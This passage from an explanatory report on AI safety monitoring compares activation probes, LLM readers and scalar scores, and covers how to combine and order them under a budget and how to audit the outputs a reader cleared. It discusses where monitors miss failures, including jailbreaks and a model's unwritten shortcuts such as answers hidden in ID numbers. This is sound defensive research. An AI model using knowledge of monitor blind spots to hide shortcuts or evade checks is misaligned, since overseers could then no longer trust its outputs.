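The probe was better on long prompts and known jailbreaks, and the reader was better when intent emerged over a conversation or from a story. Kramár and colleagues combined them in a system that used the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and called Gemini for the cases in between. When the system called Flash for 8 percent of requests, its overall error, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, was lower than that of either monitor alone. Past the best point, sending more requests to Gemini raised the error, presumably because Gemini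 began to replace correct verdicts from the probe with wrong ones. The uncertainty ranges overlap considerably, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found a similar pattern for conversations that could have serious real-world consequences, such as those involving medical advice. Averaging the scores of a probe and a reader improved the ranking even when the reader was worse than the probe, which suggests that they made different errors. Only the strongest reader, Llama 3.3 70B, gained nothing in peak performance. The combination generally matched a reader's performance with a half to a third of the compute.

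McKenzie and colleagues' method of choosing cases for the reader may not work on live traffic. They sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median, which made sense because half of the test cases were high-stakes. If only one case in a thousand is bad, almost all the cases near the median are harmless, and the doubtful ones have scores near the top.

Both studies used probes, which respond to content, and both looked for harm or risk in what users wrote, sometimes along with the model's replies. Neither tested entropy or log-probability, so they don't show that either statistic would help a monitor that reads the text detect harm.

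Before adding a second monitor, an operator should measure how many of the reader's known misses it catches and how many acceptable outputs it flags. Frequent disagreement between the two monitors doesn't show that combining them will help, since a monitor that flags at random would also often disagree with a good one. In *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small detector and a large judge disagreed on about 30 percent of their flags, yet combining them brought essentially no improvement on the validation data, where the judge scored no better than a system that flagged nothing.

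Adding another reader may not help. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) combined several language models as detectors, and no combination beat the best single model, apparently because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Combining several scores can help if the operator has labels to fit the weights. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports that trained combinations consistently beat a fixed formula and needed only a modest number of labelled examples. Even so, the best combinations of scores that use token probabilities had AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.86, depending on the model and dataset.

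### Ordering monitors under a budget

An operator who can act on only a limited number of outputs can use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, to decide which to act on first. The operator divides each alarm pattern's frequency among bad outputs by its frequency among acceptable ones, and starts with the patterns that have the highest ratio. No other rule based on the same alarms catches more bad outputs at the same false alarm rate. In the table at the start of this section, outputs flagged by both monitors come first, followed by those flagged by the reader alone, the score alone and neither. McKenzie and colleagues describe a framework by Hua and colleagues (2025) that uses the lemma to combine monitors while accounting for the cost of running each one.

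That cost is the reason to run the score first. In the same example, the score selects roughly 100,000 outputs, and reading them finds 480 bad ones, or 4.8 per thousand. Reading the other 900,000 finds 320, or 0.36 per thousand. If reading an output costs one cent, each bad output caught costs about $2 in the first group and $28 in the second. Whether to read the second group depends on how much harm a missed bad output does.

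In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this ordering on a system that shows video as it generates it. A small classifier scored the generator's internal activations for each chunk, and a video-reading model checked the chunks with suspect scores. Without protection, viewers saw an average of 46.25 harmful frames out of 81 in the test streams with unsafe prompts.

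| Policy | Harmful frames shown | Harmless streams interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever the score is high enough | 6.61 | 4.4% |
| Reader checks chunks chosen by the score | 2.35 | 0.4% |
| Reader checks every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8% |

The filtered version had the reader examine about one fifteenth as many frames of harmless video as the version that read everything. Spending the same budget on random chunks left 37.20 harmful frames. This kind of filter can't detect more than the reader would on every chunk, because only the reader can stop the video, but it causes fewer false alarms because both monitors have to agree. With a larger budget, about half of what reading everything requires, it matched the full reader's 0.91 harmful frames. The reader's quality still mattered. Replacing the video model with one that judges single frames raised the number of harmful frames left from 2.35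 to 8.26. These results may somewhat overstate the video model's performance, since it also helped produce the labels.

A score can also settle clear cases by itself. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the score is a calibrated probability of being right, the best policy needs only two thresholds. The system rejects answers below the lower one, accepts answers above the upper one and has the reader check those in between. Suppose reading an answer carries a loss of 1, releasing a wrong answer a loss of 20 and rejecting a right one a loss of 5. At a score of w, the expected loss is 20(1 − w) for accepting and 5w for rejecting. Accepting has a lower expected loss than reading when w is above 0.95, and rejecting does when w is below 0.2. This policy extends Chow's rule, described earlier, by adding the option to reject an answer unread.

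Scores near 0 or 1 reduce the number of readings needed. Calibration alone doesn't, because a calibrated score can still give every answer the same middling probability. On Sudoku puzzles, where scores were often near 0 or 1, the method reached 43.1 percent accuracy with 2.87 checks per puzzle, compared with 44.2 percent and 5.32 when it checked every step. On the hardest mathematics problems, where scores were less often near those extremes, it reached 60 percent accuracy with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5 percent and 2.8.

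Kiyani and colleagues also show why a system must sometimes check answers that look safe. If it never checks answers above the upper threshold, it can't discover that wrong answers have started to score well. Their method checks a small random share of the clear cases and adjusts the thresholds based on what it finds. If a case has a 1 percent chance of being checked, a wrong answer found there is given a weight of 100, because it represents about a hundred like it.

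When a monitor that reads outputs can also change them, using it on every output can give worse results than using it selectively. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) used a score to choose when a coding agent should generate alternative steps and have a verifier rank them. The agent solved 72.28 percent of its tasks when only 0.47 percent of steps were verified, but 67.16 percent when every step was verified, apparently because the verifier sometimes replaced a good step with a worse one. *BudgetVerify* (2026), which sends financial questions to cheaper or more expensive checks, likewise found that selective checking sometimes matched or beat running the strongest check on every question, possibly because that check revised correct answers.

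### Filter, second opinion or audit?

A scalar score is useful as a filter when a service has a good reader that is too expensive or too slow to use on every output. The score has to rank bad outputs above most of the traffic, but it can raise many false alarms because each leads only to an extra reading. If the reader is cheap, the saving may not justify missing more bad outputs. In *StepShield*, a language model judges an agent's step for $0.0003, and simple text patterns settle 74.2 percent of steps without it. This lowers the cost of monitoring a million steps from $300 to about $77. Where undetected failures are expensive, an operator might prefer to pay the full $300 to have the model judge every step.

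Adding a scalar score makes sense when the reading monitor already sees everything and the operator knows of a type of failure it tends to miss. For example, a probe can be added for known jailbreaks, or TRACE for shortcuts the model doesn't write down. Entropy may help when the reading monitor can't look up obscure facts, except on citations. In each case, the operator has to show on labelled examples that the score catches more of the reading monitor's misses than a stricter reading monitor would at the same false alarm rate. It is usually better to give the reading monitor a lookup tool or the missing source document if that would let it catch those failures itself.

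To audit a reader, people recheck some of the outputs it cleared. A score too weak to justify an alarm can still help them choose which ones. In the example at the start of the section, a thousand cleared outputs with suspect scores contain about 1.2 bad ones, and a thousand with normal scores contain 0.09, so an hour spent rechecking the suspect group finds about 13 times as many bad outputs. Audits can also use slow measures such as TRACE, because nobody is waiting for the result. Wang and colleagues divided a model's responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed. It found the answers hidden in the ID numbers, but missed them when the groups were based on a reader's verdicts.

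An operator who selects suspect outputs for audit will overestimate the reading monitor's miss rate unless they weight each miss by the inverse of its chance of being selected. The audit should also include some outputs with normal scores, because the 80 bad outputs per million that both monitors missed are among them.
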